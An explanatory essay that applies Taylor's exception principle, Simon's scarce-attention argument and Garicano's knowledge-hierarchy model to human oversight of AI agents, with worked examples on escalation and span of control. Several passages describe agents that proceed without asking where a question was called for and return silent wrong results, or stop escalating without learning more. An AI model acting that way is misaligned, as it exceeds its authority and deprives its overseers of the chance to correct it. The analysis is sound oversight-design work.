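# Management by exception and knowledge hierarchies as models for overseeing AI agents

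## What are management by exception and knowledge hierarchies, and why apply them to AI agents?

Under management by exception, subordinates settle routine cases themselves and pass only the unusual ones up to their manager, because the manager's attention is scarce. In a knowledge hierarchy, workers know the solutions to common problems and the layers above them know the solutions to rarer ones. Both ideas come from the study of factories and firms. They are relevant to AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf, because companies now sell these agents and one person can start more of them than they can watch.

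A blog post by the software vendor Pulser gives a hypothetical example of a programmer running three agents in parallel. The first is waiting for her to confirm that it may delete a file. The second has run into a type error (a mismatch between kinds of data in a program) and asks how to proceed. The third finished two minutes ago, and she has not noticed. AI companies already design for this situation. In *Agent view in Claude Code*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced a screen that shows which of a user's coding agents are waiting for an answer, still working or done. The user can open a panel with a waiting agent's question and type a reply there.

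The screen shows the two open questions side by side, but the programmer can read only one at a time, so one agent waits while she deals with the other. She might also wonder why both questions came to her. A more capable AI system could perhaps have settled the type error, but the answer to the deletion question depends on what she is willing to permit.

### Taylor's exception principle

Managers were overloaded with reports long before computers. In *Shop Management*, first published in 1903, Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer known for timing factory work with a stopwatch, described the head of a big firm "fairly swamped" under "an ocean of letters and reports" (Taylor, 1911). The manager thinks that he must initial or stamp every one, and believes that this keeps him in close touch with the business. Taylor recommended the reverse, which he called the exception principle.

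In his procedure, the manager receives only condensed reports, which cover every element of the management and always compare the present figures with others. An assistant first goes through them and marks every departure from past averages or from the standards, "both the especially good and especially bad exceptions". The manager can then see in a few minutes where things are going well or badly, which leaves him free to consider broad policy and to study the character and fitness of the important men under him.

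In Taylor's system, a machinist whose output has dropped by a fifth need not know that this is unusual or tell anyone, because the assistant finds the drop by comparing his results with a standard. This requires a standard set in advance and reliable reports, and Taylor spent much of the book on both. He wanted uniform tools and methods throughout the shop and a fixed time for every job. Each man would have a daily task with a bonus attached, so the first time his output fell short, he would lose that day's bonus and management would notice at once. To make the reports reliable, Taylor had each workman write his hours and the other details of the job on a single card, and the planning office refused to enter his pay until he had filled in the card correctly.

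The exception principle frees the time of the person at the top by using more of other people's time, so it requires staff. Taylor accepted the expense, and he thought most manufacturers were wrong to keep the number of "non-producers" (foremen, clerks, draughtsmen, officers and so on) as low as possible. He had compared three of the largest and most successful companies in one industry. The French and German works had one non-producer for every six to seven producers, and the American works had one for about every seven. A fourth works in the same business, notorious for bad management, had one for about every eleven. Four companies are thin evidence, and Taylor did nothing to separate the effect of staffing from other differences between them.

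### Simon on scarce attention

Taylor blamed managers' overload on poor methods. Herbert Simon, who studied organisations, psychology and computing and won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, gave a more general explanation. In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), he argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. As a result, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and somebody has to decide how to allocate the attention available.

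The recipient therefore bears most of the cost of information. Simon, whom Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length, urged his friends to calculate what their newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The result alarmed them, but they did not cancel their subscriptions.

From this Simon drew a rule for designing any information-processing system, whether a computer or a new department. The system reduces the demand on everyone else's attention only if the information it takes over from others exceeds the information it produces, or, in his words, only if "it listens and thinks more than it speaks". He called such a system an information condenser. *Information and Attention*, an essay on the same talk, quotes him as saying that a condenser can either receive and store information that other people would otherwise have to take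 in, or filter and transform information into something that takes fewer hours to read. Simon thought designers should begin with how much information a system will allow them to withhold, rather than with what it will supply, where they usually begin.

Taylor's assistant is a condenser in this sense, but an AI agent may not be. An agent that reads 300 customer complaints and returns the twelve about late deliveries passes Simon's test, because someone would otherwise have read all 300. An agent that turns a two-line request into 2,000 lines of code saves its user a lot of typing, but it also creates 2,000 lines that nobody had to read before. An agent can therefore save labour without saving attention. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, the programmer Willison (2025) explains that he doubted several coding agents at once would help him because AI-generated code needs review,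 so the natural bottleneck is how fast he can review it. He has since begun to run agents in parallel despite those misgivings.

Organisation theorists built on Simon's idea. Jay Galbraith's *Organization Design* (1974) used Simon's account of the limits of human thinking to explain why a firm's form depends on how uncertain its tasks are. In *Attention and Organizations*, Jonaityte and Warglien count control systems, communication, corporate governance and incentives among the mechanisms that guide attention inside a firm. Taylor's comparative reports are one such control system, and his pay cards are an incentive.

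Simon's rule covers how much a system withholds, but not which cases a subordinate may keep from the manager. A condenser that withheld the wrong twelve complaints would still pass the test. Taylor's rule was to pass up whatever departs from the standard, while workers in a knowledge hierarchy pass up whatever they cannot solve.

### Knowledge hierarchies

At a telephone help desk, for example, the person who answers can reset a password and handle the ten or twenty other things that callers mostly want. A fault outside that list goes to a technician, and the rare fault that the technician can't fix goes to an engineer. The first person passes a call on because they don't know the answer, without comparing the call with a standard. *Information and Attention* describes a similar arrangement for leaders and their staff. Leaders can expect most operational problems never to reach them if the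 people close to the problems can solve most of them and know which conditions require a call for help.

Taylor came close to the idea when he argued that almost any job that recurs often enough to fill much of a man's year should go to a trained labourer rather than a more expensive mechanic, however much dexterity it takes. So how often a job comes up decides who should do it. He did not work out what the labourer should do when he meets a job outside his training, or how many such jobs one mechanic could take on. The economist Luis Garicano worked out both in a 2000 model that derives the whole arrangement from the cost of learning and the cost of asking for help.

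An exception can be found in two ways. In Taylor's shop, someone else detects it from the results. In a knowledge hierarchy, the worker detects it and has to report it. The second way takes much less effort because it needs neither a standard nor an assistant, but it depends on workers who recognize when a problem is beyond their knowledge and are willing to admit it.

### Exceptions and escalation

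With AI agents, "exception" has to cover questions of authority as well as hard problems. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, defines an agent by four components: a goal, a generator that works out courses of action while the agent runs, a memory, and an interface through which it acts and observes. This definition is stricter than common usage because it excludes systems with no lasting memory. Foster argues that authority is not a component of the agent because it belongs to the relation between the agent and the person it acts for. Being able to delete a database or spend money does not authorise an agent to do so for every goal.

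An exception is a case that the agent should not settle alone because it lacks the ability, a fact, the user's preference or permission. An agent that books a business trip could meet all four. It may be unable to complete the airline's booking form, or it may not have a passport number. It may not know whether the user would accept a cheaper flight that leaves at five in the morning. The only fare left may be above the limit that the user set.

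Escalating means passing an exception up to a person or to a more capable system, and the choice between them depends on what the agent lacks. A stronger AI system may well be able to handle the booking form, but it cannot settle the early flight or the spending limit unless the traveller has already said what they want, because expertise does not answer those questions. In a firm, a question usually goes up to someone with more knowledge, whereas an agent's question may go to someone who knows less about the task but has the right to decide.

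Foster uses the term "escalation policy" for the criteria that determine whether an agent pauses or proceeds. The policy has to balance the delay and drained attention that an interruption causes against the risk that the agent acts alone and does something irreversible or unwanted. He adds that the agent itself may have to reason about whether to escalate. He argues for what computer scientists should build, but reports no measurements of how well agents make this decision.

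The last term, span of control, is the number of workers or agents that one manager can serve. In *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents*, Rémy Duthu (2026), an engineer who writes on the blog of the software company Mergify, applies the term to his own work. He recalls limiting himself to two coding agents because a third overloaded him, much as a manager can handle only so many reports. Eleven weeks later he sometimes ran a dozen. This is only one engineer's account, but it suggests that the span for agents depends heavily on how a person organises the work.

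### Three ways to oversee an agent

A person can approve every action, see only the exceptions, or see only the results. In a hypothetical task, an agent takes 60 actions, two of which raise a real question, and the finished work takes 15 minutes to check properly.

If the person approves every action, the agent sends an approval prompt (a request to allow a single action) before each of the 60. At ten seconds each, the prompts take only ten minutes in total, but they interrupt the person 60 times, so the person can hardly do anything else in the meantime. The demand on the person grows with the number of actions, whether or not any of them matters. In return, the person has a chance to stop each action before it happens. Taylor's manager with his stamp was in the same position, and Taylor's doubt about him applies here too, that feeling in close touch with the work doesn't prove that he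 was.

If the person sees only exceptions, the same task produces two questions, which take four minutes at two minutes each. The demand on the person's time then grows with the number of exceptions. This saves a lot of time, but the benefit depends entirely on whether the agent asks the right two questions. If a third action also called for a question and the agent went ahead without asking, the person will receive a wrong result that looks finished. This silent error never enters the queue, so the person cannot catch it by answering questions more carefully.

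An overseer who sees only results leaves the agent free to choose its methods and holds it answerable for the outcome. Taylor knew this arrangement from the shops of his day and granted that it made sense on paper. But he wrote that in ninety-nine cases out of a hundred, managers let the workman choose his own methods and didn't hold him strictly to account until the quality or quantity became almost a scandal. The 15 minutes of checking are easy to skip when the work looks fine and more of it is on the way. Taylor wanted inspection to run smoothly before anyone pushed the men for more output, since otherwise quality would probably fall as quantity rose. Agents also act on live systems, and a check at the end comes too late for some effects of their actions, which Foster points out are difficult or impossible to undo.

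The programmer in the opening example has all of these at once. The file deletion is an approval prompt, the type error is an exception, and the third agent's work is a result she hasn't looked at yet. Most real set-ups mix these rules, and the practical choice is which rule to apply to each action.

### From the firm to the agent

Applying the theory of the firm to AI agents means matching the parts of the theory to the parts of an agent system. In the theory, a knowledge hierarchy has workers, who produce, and solvers, who do not produce but answer the questions workers cannot. Each question takes some of a solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer, and this time is called the helping cost.

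| In the firm | With AI agents | What has to be true for the match to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Agent | The agent can tell when a case is beyond it |
| Solver | Person | The person judges the case better than the agent would |
| Question | Escalation | The agent sends the question up instead of guessing |
| Helping cost | Minutes that a person spends on each escalation | Questions come singly enough for the person to give each one its minutes |

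The match is a hypothesis, and any line of the table could be false. The second line seems least likely to hold in the long run. Foster raises the problem of how less capable supervisors, human or machine, can oversee more capable systems, and a knowledge hierarchy has no role for a solver who knows less than the worker. The fourth line already fails for a few minutes in the programmer's case, when two questions arrive together.

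The hypothesis can also be tested. If the match holds, a person who needs fewer minutes per escalation should be able to serve more agents, and agents that solve more cases alone should escalate fewer questions without letting more errors through. If the agents ask fewer questions but produce as many wrong results or more, they have stopped asking without having learned more. People can then no longer use the easier method of relying on the agents' questions to find exceptions, and have to return to Taylor's method of comparing results with a standard.

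## How does Garicano's model decide who handles which problem?

In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, Garicano (2000) worked out which problems front-line workers should learn to solve and which they should pass on. Someone setting up a help desk has to make the same choice. Teaching all the first-line staff to fix every fault is expensive because most of them would rarely use most of what they had learned, but if they learn nothing, the technician gets too many calls.

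The economist Harold Demsetz had summarized the underlying idea as "Direction substitutes for education". *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) quotes him in its survey of the models that grew out of Garicano's. A worker who can get directions doesn't need to learn everything. But giving directions takes somebody's time, so the model balances that time against the learning it saves.

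### What a lone worker should learn

Each worker in the model spends one unit of time, say a day, on one problem. The day yields one unit of output if the worker knows the solution and nothing otherwise. A failure does no damage beyond the lost day, and solving a rare problem is worth no more than solving a common one.

Garicano's model orders all possible problems along a line that starts at 0, from the most common to the rarest. F(z) is the share of problems that fall between 0 and z, so a worker who has learned everything up to z can solve that share of whatever comes in. The density f(z) measures how common the problems at z are, so it falls as z grows. Learning costs c per unit of length, for common and rare problems alike. Garicano writes of "the most common or easiest problems" when summarizing the model, but the mathematics orders problems by how often they come up, and difficulty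 plays no separate part.

A worker with nobody to ask, who learns up to z, can expect a net output of

F(z) − cz.

Learning a little more at z adds f(z) to the worker's output and c to the cost, so the worker should keep learning until f(z) falls to c. Problems beyond that point are too rare to be worth learning to solve. The worker will still occasionally meet one and produce nothing that day.

As an illustration, suppose F(z) = 1 − exp(−z), where exp(−z) is 2.718 raised to the power −z, and c is 0.2. Then 63% of problems lie between 0 and 1, another 23% between 1 and 2, about 9% between 2 and 3, and 5% above 3. The density, exp(−z), falls to 0.2 at z = 1.61, so the lone worker stops learning there. The worker then solves 80% of problems, and learning uses up 0.32 units of output, leaving 0.48. Learning up to 3 would raise the share solved to 95%, but it would use up 0.60 units and leave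 0.35.

A worker who works alone and learns to fix a fault that turns up one day in a hundred uses that knowledge only one day in a hundred. If a hundred such workers learn the same fix, each spends effort learning it, although between them they need it only about once a day.

### Adding someone to ask

Suppose that some people become solvers, who answer questions instead of producing. Workers learn to handle problems from 0 to z, and solvers learn to handle those from z to a further point, Z. With probability 1 − F(z), a worker meets a problem beyond z and passes it to a solver. If the problem lies below Z, the solver knows the answer, and the worker produces as if they had known it themselves. Each worker's expected output is therefore F(Z), even though the worker learned only as far as z.

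Garicano assumes that the solver spends h units of time on each question and that the worker loses no time by asking. The solver spends this time even on questions she can't answer, because she has to look into a problem to find out whether she knows the solution. And h is less than 1, because telling someone how to solve a problem takes less time than doing the work.

These assumptions are enough to fix the span of control. A team of n workers sends up n(1 − F(z)) questions a day on average, and they take hn(1 − F(z)) units of the solver's time. She has one unit, so

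hn(1 − F(z)) ≤ 1,

and the largest number of workers she can serve is

n = 1 / (h(1 − F(z))).

The solver's own limit, Z, is not in this formula, so a solver who has learned twice as much as a colleague can serve no more workers, though she will answer more of their questions. The span depends on how much the workers can solve alone and on how long each question takes. If workers ask half as often, the span doubles, and it doubles again if each question takes half the time.

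To continue the example, suppose workers learn up to 1, solvers cover 1 to 3, and h is 0.2, so a solver can take five questions a day. Workers pass up 36.8% of their problems, so each worker uses about 0.074 of a solver's day. One solver can therefore serve about 13.6 workers, and five solvers can serve about 68. About one in seven of the questions passed up will lie beyond 3, and the solver will spend 0.2 of a day on each of these without solving it.

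With one solver's help, 13.6 workers solve 95% of their problems, which gives 12.9 units of output. Learning uses up 0.2 units for each worker, or 2.7 in all, and 0.4 for the solver. That leaves 9.8 units among 14.6 people, or about 0.67 per head, against 0.48 for people working alone. Part of the gain comes from higher output, which rises from 0.80 to 0.89 per head even counting the solver, who produces nothing herself. The rest comes from the output used for learning, which falls from 0.32 to 0.21 per head because most people learn less than they would alone.

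The advantage holds up fairly well when helping takes more time. With the same division of knowledge, h would have to rise from 0.2 to about 0.84 before people did as well alone. At that point a solver could serve only about three workers.

The limits of 1 and 3 were chosen for easy sums and are not the best ones. Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, derive the rule that the solver should keep learning until nf(Z) = c. This is the lone worker's rule with f multiplied by n, because n workers draw on what she learns. At Z = 3, nf(Z) is about 0.68, well above the cost of 0.2, so she has stopped too early, while the workers have learned too much. The best arrangement with a single layer of solvers has workers stop at about 0.44 and solvers at about 3.66, which raises net output to 0.71 per head. One solver then serves about 7.8 workers, down from 13.6.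 The wider span in the first version required extra learning by the workers that outweighed the saving in solvers, so a wide span of control is not a goal in itself.

### The four properties of the best arrangement

So far the example has assumed that workers take the common problems and solvers the rare ones. Garicano didn't assume it. He let people divide their time between producing and helping in any way, learn any set of problems, and ask one another in any order. He then proved that the arrangement yielding the most output per head must have four properties:

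1. Everyone specialises either in producing or in solving other people's problems, and only one class of people produces.
2. What one class knows does not overlap with what another class knows.
3. Production workers learn the most common problems and solvers learn the exceptions, and each layer up the chain of questions knows rarer problems than the layer below.
4. The organisation is a pyramid, in which each layer is smaller than the one beneath it.

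Managers specialise in answering questions because each hour of helping is worth as much as the last. Garicano and Prat point out that if a manager's first hour is well spent answering questions, so are all her others. Learning to solve problems that workers can already solve would waste her effort, because those problems never reach her.

The organization forms a pyramid because fewer problems reach each higher level. Suppose a firm with 1,000 workers adds a second layer of solvers for problems beyond 3. The workers pass up 368 problems a day. Each takes a solver 0.2 of a day, so the first layer needs about 74 solvers. They can't answer about 50 of the problems, which occupy ten people in the second layer.

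The third property is management by exception, in which workers handle the most common problems and each successive class of solvers handles rarer ones. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg explain it by considering an organisation that breaks this rule, where the solvers can handle a stretch of fairly common problems and the workers who ask them can handle an equally long stretch of rarer ones. If the two groups swapped stretches, learning costs would stay the same because each group would learn as much as before, and output would stay the same because the organisation would still know the same solutions. But the workers would meet fewer problems they couldn't solve, so they would ask fewer questions and use less of the solvers' time. The original arrangement therefore can't have been the best one.

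In the example, suppose the workers instead learned the problems between 1 and 2, and the solvers learned those from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. The workers would still learn one unit and the solvers two, and the team could still solve 95% of problems. But the workers would pass 77% of problems up to the solvers instead of 37%, so one solver could serve only 6.5 workers, less than half as many as under the rule.

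Managers had described this way of working from experience. Garicano and Prat quote Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, as saying of his job in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but it is on exceptions". The swap explains why this makes sense for someone in his position, even if he would also be good at the routine jobs. In the basic model everyone starts out identical, and the solver differs from the worker only in what she has learned. The arrangement would work equally well if their roles were exchanged.

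### Why questions climb one layer at a time

In this model, a problem goes first to the nearest solver. If she can't solve it, it goes to someone who can solve rarer problems, and so on until somebody solves it or a solution becomes too unlikely. This seems roundabout, because a worker who could tell which expert had the answer would go straight to that expert, and no layer would waste time on problems it couldn't solve.

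Garicano's model rules this out by assuming that it is hard to match a problem with the person who can solve it. In Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's words, workers "don't know what they don't know". A worker who meets an unfamiliar problem can tell that she has no solution, but not whether the problem is slightly unusual or extremely rare. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg think the assumption fits cases where people can't easily write their knowledge down. At the help desk, the first line may hear only that a customer's screen has gone blank, which could mean a loose cable or a failed server.

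In *Improving the Organization of Knowledge in Production by Screening Problems*, Carmona and Laohakunakorn (2024) relaxed the assumption by letting people learn to screen problems, which means identifying what kind a problem is without being able to solve it. Screening, like solving, takes time and costs something to learn. When screening costs as much as solving, the best organisation is Garicano's hierarchy. When it costs little enough, workers learn to screen every problem that neither they nor the top managers can solve, and they send each one directly to someone who can solve it. Problems that workers can neither solve nor identify go straight to the top managers, who know the rarest solutions. At costs in between, the best organisation is a mixture of the two.

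The case for giving workers the common problems is quite general, because the swap argument depends only on some problems being more common than others. Passing unsolved problems up layer by layer is harder to justify in general, since that also depends on people being bad at telling which kind of problem they have.

### When learning or asking gets cheaper

The lone worker's rule doesn't apply in a hierarchy, because a worker who meets a problem she hasn't learned can ask a solver instead of losing the day. If workers learn a little more at z, they ask less often, which saves h × f(z) of a solver's time. The learning still costs c per worker. Workers should therefore learn until that cost equals the value of the solver's time saved, with the time valued at what it costs to employ and train the solver.

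Lowering the two costs therefore has opposite effects on how much workers learn. If the cost of learning falls, it is best for workers to learn more and settle more cases alone. If the cost of asking falls, each avoided question saves less, so it is best for them to learn less and ask more. The table shows the best arrangement with one layer of solvers when either cost falls by a quarter from the example's 0.2. The last row keeps both costs at 0.2 but changes what solvers have to know.

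| Case | Workers learn up to | Solvers learn up to | Share of problems passed up | Workers per solver | Net output per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.2, h = 0.2 | 0.44 | 3.66 | 64% | 7.8 | 0.71 |
| Cheaper learning, c = 0.15 | 0.64 | 4.15 | 52% | 9.5 | 0.75 |
| Cheaper asking, h = 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.72 | 80% | 8.3 | 0.76 |
| c = 0.2, h = 0.2, and solvers must also know what workers know | 0.35 | 3.57 | 71% | 7.1 | 0.70 |

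Both changes raise output and let one solver serve more workers, so they are hard to tell apart only from the span of control. They differ in the share of cases that workers decide alone, which is nearly half when learning is easier and only a fifth when asking is easier. The span widens in the first case because workers ask fewer questions, and in the second because the solver answers them faster.

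Garicano and Prat use this result to argue that the effect of information technology on firms depends on the technology, contrary to the common view that it flattens firms and hands decisions to the people at the bottom. A company-wide planning system gives every worker access to records, which makes knowledge easier to acquire, so workers need their managers less often. Wireless communication makes it easier to ask for help, so managers step in more often. Garicano and Prat cite plant-level data from several countries as consistent with this.

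The last row of the table concerns the claim that workers' and solvers' knowledge should not overlap. In Garicano's original model, a solver can answer a question about a rare problem without knowing the common ones. Garicano and Prat consider a version in which she needs the workers' knowledge as well as her own. An engineer, for example, would struggle to diagnose a strange fault in a machine without knowing how it normally works. The formula for the span of control stays the same because she still spends h on each question, but the solver now has to learn everything from 0 to Z.

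With one layer of solvers the loss is small, because many workers share the cost of one solver's education. In the earlier example, where workers stop at 1, the solver's learning cost rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and net output falls from 0.67 to 0.66 per head. Once everyone readjusts to the new requirement, workers learn slightly less than before, because learning one more problem no longer spares the solver from learning it. The loss would be larger in a tall hierarchy, since each layer would have to learn everything the layers below it knew.

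### Other reasons for a hierarchy

Other economists have explained hierarchies by limits on how fast people can process information. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modelled managers as information processors with limited capacity and judged a firm by how many it needed and how long it took to reach a decision. Garicano and Prat note the odd result that even the top manager should read some raw data to minimise delay, because she would otherwise be idle while waiting for reports. *The Firm as a Communication Network* (Bolton and Dewatripont, 1994) models the time people take to absorb information from others, which they can reduce by specialising in one type of information. It finds that people delegate to subordinates only when they are overloaded themselves. In both models, people send information up the hierarchy so that someone can combine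 it, whereas in Garicano's model they send up the problems they cannot solve.

The economist Alan Beggs also included delay in *Queues and Hierarchies* (2001), where workers differ in the range of tasks they can perform. A hierarchy saves money by letting unskilled workers handle most tasks, but tasks that pass through several layers take longer to reach someone who can do them. An older approach, which Garicano and Prat take from Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, is closer to Taylor's version of management by exception. Team members act independently until one of them observes something on a list of emergency signals, and then they all confer, at a fixed cost. The designer has to decide which signals go on the list.

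### What the model takes for granted

The span formula and the four properties depend on assumptions, some of which are easy to miss because they seem natural for human workers.

1. Workers recognise what they cannot solve. They may not know what kind of problem they have, but they always know that they don't have the answer. Nobody in the model produces a wrong solution and believes it is right.
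2. Workers report every problem they can't solve. In the example, suppose that they kept quiet about a quarter of these, or failed to notice them. The solver could then serve 18 workers where she had served 13.6, and anyone who measured the organisation by its span would see an improvement. The share of problems solved would meanwhile have dropped from 95% to 87%.
3. Incentives play no part. Everyone wants the organisation to produce as much as possible, so no worker hides a question to look competent and no solver brushes one off to get home early. Garicano and Prat treat incentives as a separate strand of organisational economics, and much of their survey concerns attempts to join the two.
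4. Problems are independent of one another, and the time they take averages out. The constraint on the solver's day uses the average number of questions, as if exactly that number arrived every day. A solver with her full 13.6 workers has no slack at all, so on a day with eight questions rather than five, three would have to wait, and the model has no place for waiting.
5. The people higher up know the rarer solutions. If solvers knew only what the workers knew, every question would still cost h and none would get an answer. The firm would do better to send the solvers back to production.
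6. No problem ever comes up twice. Problems lie on a continuous line, so the chance of meeting exactly the same one again is zero, and Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg note that communication therefore involves no learning. An answer is good for one case only. If problems did recur, a worker could remember the answer and ask less often the next time, and the time a solver spent on a question would partly be an investment in fewer questions later.

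## What changes in the model when AI agents do the routine work?

Each worker in Garicano's model has one day to spend on one problem and has to learn everything they know, but a company can run as many copies of an AI agent as it can pay for, and all the copies know the same things. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) puts agents like these into a knowledge hierarchy and works out which jobs people would then do and what they would earn.

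### More agents than people can supervise

People in this model have different, fixed amounts of knowledge. Someone with knowledge z can solve a share z of all problems, including everything that a less knowledgeable person can solve. Firms have at most two layers. As in Garicano's model, each question takes a fraction h of a solver's time, so she can serve 1/(h(1 − z)) workers with knowledge z.

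Ide and Talamàs model AI as a technology that turns computing power into agents, each of which can do as much in a day as a person with the same knowledge. All the agents have the same level of knowledge, because anyone who rents computing power will run the best system available on it. People would use a weaker system only if it needed much less computing power.

Computing power is plentiful relative to human time, so there are more agents than people can work with, and some agents have to work alone. But there is also more work than people and agents together can do, so nobody is unemployed. These assumptions determine what an agent costs. If agents can solve 42.5% of problems, an agent working alone produces 0.425 units of output a day on average, and competition among firms makes that the daily rent for any agent. A person who knows as much as the agents also earns 0.425 a day, because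 a firm could replace that person with an agent.

### Who changes roles and who gains

Ide and Talamàs call AI basic if it knows as much as someone who was a worker before it arrived, and advanced if it knows as much as someone who was a solver. In their illustrations, people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and answering a question takes a solver half a day. Without AI, people who can solve less than about 76% of problems are workers and the rest are solvers. So an agent that solves 42.5% of problems is basic, and one that solves 85% is advanced.

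Basic agents compete with people for routine work, which lowers workers' pay. Lower pay for workers makes solvers more valuable, so the more knowledgeable workers become solvers. In the example, nearly everyone who can solve more than 53% of problems now answers questions, and those who can solve more than 70% answer only the agents' questions. The remaining human workers lose their best solvers and get worse answers. Ide and Talamàs illustrate this with a study of investment banks, where junior analysts grew more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks that had involved the juniors.

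Advanced agents instead move the less knowledgeable solvers back to routine work, because the agents can answer questions cheaply. People at the bottom get better answers than before, and people at the top use agents as workers.

In another version of the model, the AI can answer people's questions but can't take on work of its own. Agents that nobody consults sit idle, so the price of an agent falls to zero and the people who consult agents keep all the benefit. The table gives daily pay for the two ends of the range, calculated from the formulas of Ide and Talamàs. The person who knows nothing still earns something because she can take on a problem and ask the AI for the answer.

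| Case | Pay of someone who knows nothing | Pay of someone who knows everything |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Basic AI, autonomous | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Basic AI, adviser only | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Advanced AI, autonomous | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Advanced AI, adviser only | 0.85 | 1.24 |

The least knowledgeable people do best when AI only advises, and the most knowledgeable do best when it is autonomous. With autonomous AI, people whose knowledge matches the agents' are always worse off. In the example, their pay drops from 0.58 to 0.43 when the agents are basic, and from 1.00 to 0.85 when they are advanced.

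Total output is higher with autonomous AI because no computing power goes unused. An autonomous agent can do everything an adviser can, and when nobody needs its advice, it can take on a problem and solve it some of the time, while an idle adviser would produce nothing.

Ide and Talamàs use the distinction between advisers and autonomous workers to reconcile evidence that seems to conflict. A chat assistant for customer support staff helped the least experienced most, but after ChatGPT appeared, job advertisements for entry-level office work declined and those for senior roles increased. The chat assistant was an adviser, and they think firms treated ChatGPT more like a basic autonomous worker. This is an interpretation of separate studies, none of which varied the AI's autonomy.

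The results also depend on how much work there is. Ide and Talamàs show that if computing power outgrows the supply of work, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, though the most knowledgeable people still handle the problems that AI cannot solve. Garicano (2025) concentrates on this case in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* and argues that once computing power is free, a very capable AI leads to a "Great Compression" of wages if it can only advise, and to "Full dystopia (or utopia?)" if it is autonomous, because people have almost nothing to contribute.

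### Cases handled per human hour

The person who knows everything can serve three or four basic autonomous agents or more than thirteen advanced ones, but she earns 2.00 with either kind. In both cases she has time to answer only two questions a day, and each answer adds one unit of output.

For a company whose agents cost almost nothing to run, the useful measure is therefore how many cases one hour of human time can cover. If agents settle a share F of cases alone and each of the others takes a person h hours, the answer is

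cases per human hour = 1 / (h(1 − F)).

Suppose each question takes a person six minutes, so h is 0.1 and the person can answer ten questions an hour. If agents settle 90% of cases alone, one hour of the person's time covers 100 cases. At 95% it covers 200, and at 99% it covers 1,000. Going from 90% to 95% therefore adds 100 cases an hour, while going from 95% to 99% adds 800.

These figures assume that a question still takes six minutes when agents ask fewer of them, which is unlikely if agents learn to settle the simple cases first. Suppose that out of every 100 cases, agents pass up ten. Nine take a person three minutes each and one takes 33 minutes, so the ten take an hour, or six minutes on average. If the agents then learn to settle the nine short ones, they settle 99% of cases alone and ask 90% fewer questions, but the remaining case still takes 33 minutes, so the person's work falls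 by only 45%. One human hour now covers about 180 cases, rather than the 1,000 it would cover if the remaining case took six minutes.

If the agents had instead learned to settle the one long case, they would settle only 91% alone, but the nine short questions would take people 27 minutes, so an hour of their time would cover about 220 cases. The share of cases that agents settle alone is therefore a poor guide to how much human time they save. A company needs to know how many minutes people spend on exceptions for every 100 cases, which it can measure directly.

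Being able to handle many cases per hour is also useful only if that many cases arrive. If 200 arrive each hour, the agents settle 99% of them, and the person spends six minutes on each of the other two, the person has 12 minutes of work an hour.

### When neither the person nor the agent knows more

In the models so far, whoever knows more also knows everything the others know. Current AI systems don't fit this description, since they are better than people at some things and worse at others. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) therefore gives knowledge two dimensions, and a person or machine has to know enough on both to solve a problem. A tax question, for example, might require knowledge of tax law and of the client's business. The machine knows more law than the human adviser, who knows more about the client.

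This divides all problems into four regions. The shares below come from a numerical example in one of Ide and Talamàs's proofs.

| Region | Who can solve these problems alone | Problems out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| B | Both the person and the machine | 10 |
| H | Only the person | 20 |
| A | Only the machine | 30 |
| N | Neither | 40 |

Region N includes a smaller region, HA, where the person and the machine could succeed together. The machine can handle the law, which is too hard for the person, and the person understands the client's situation, which is too obscure for the machine. Suppose 24 of the 40 problems in N are in HA.

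In the main version of the model, machines try every problem first and refer the ones they can't solve to people. A person takes as long to handle a referral as to handle a new problem. Ide and Talamàs assume this to remove the usual reason for having a hierarchy, which is that answering a question takes less time than doing the work.

The hierarchy can be worthwhile even so. A person working alone would solve 30 of every 100 problems. The machine solves 40 and refers 60, and the person can solve 20 of those, or 33%. Her success rate rises slightly because the machine removes 30 problems she couldn't have solved and only 10 she could. Ide and Talamàs call this screening. If she knew everything the machine knew, screening could never help, because the machine would remove only problems she could have solved and the rest would be harder for her than average.

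If the person can also build on what the machine has worked out, she solves the 24 problems in HA, bringing her total to 44 of the 60 referrals, or 73%. Ide and Talamàs call this integration.

The two effects determine what happens when the machine improves in its weak area. Suppose it learns more about clients and can now solve nine of the 20 problems that only the person could solve before, and 22 of the 24 in HA, so it refers 29 problems instead of 60.

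- If the person can't build on the machine's work, she solves 11 of the 29 referrals, and her success rate rises from 33% to 38%. Fewer problems need her, but she wastes less time on problems she can't solve.
- If she can build on it, she solves 13 of the 29, and her success rate falls from 73% to 45%. Every problem the machine has taken over is one that she would have helped to solve.

A person's pay in this model equals her success rate on referrals, so the same improvement in the machine raises her pay in the first case and lowers it in the second. Even in the first case, the effect on her pay depends on which problems the machine learns to solve. If it had learned ten of the person's 20 problems and 19 of those in HA, her success rate would have fallen slightly, to 32%.

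This also affects how to measure people's contribution. Researchers often compare AI working alone with AI and a person working together. Without integration, the gap between the two in the example shrinks from 20 problems in 100 to 11, which makes the person look less useful even though each hour she spends on referrals produces more than before.

### What "up" means when the agent knows more

In Garicano's model, a question goes up to someone who knows rarer solutions, whereas in *The Turing Valley* it only goes to whoever tries next. Ide and Talamàs show that screening can also be worthwhile when people try first and machines take the problems that people fail to solve, so either people or machines can be the first layer.

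Sending a question to a person therefore makes sense only when she still knows something the agent doesn't or when the decision is hers to make. Other referrals take her time without producing an answer. In the example, two-thirds of referrals fail this way without integration, and each takes as long as a successful one.

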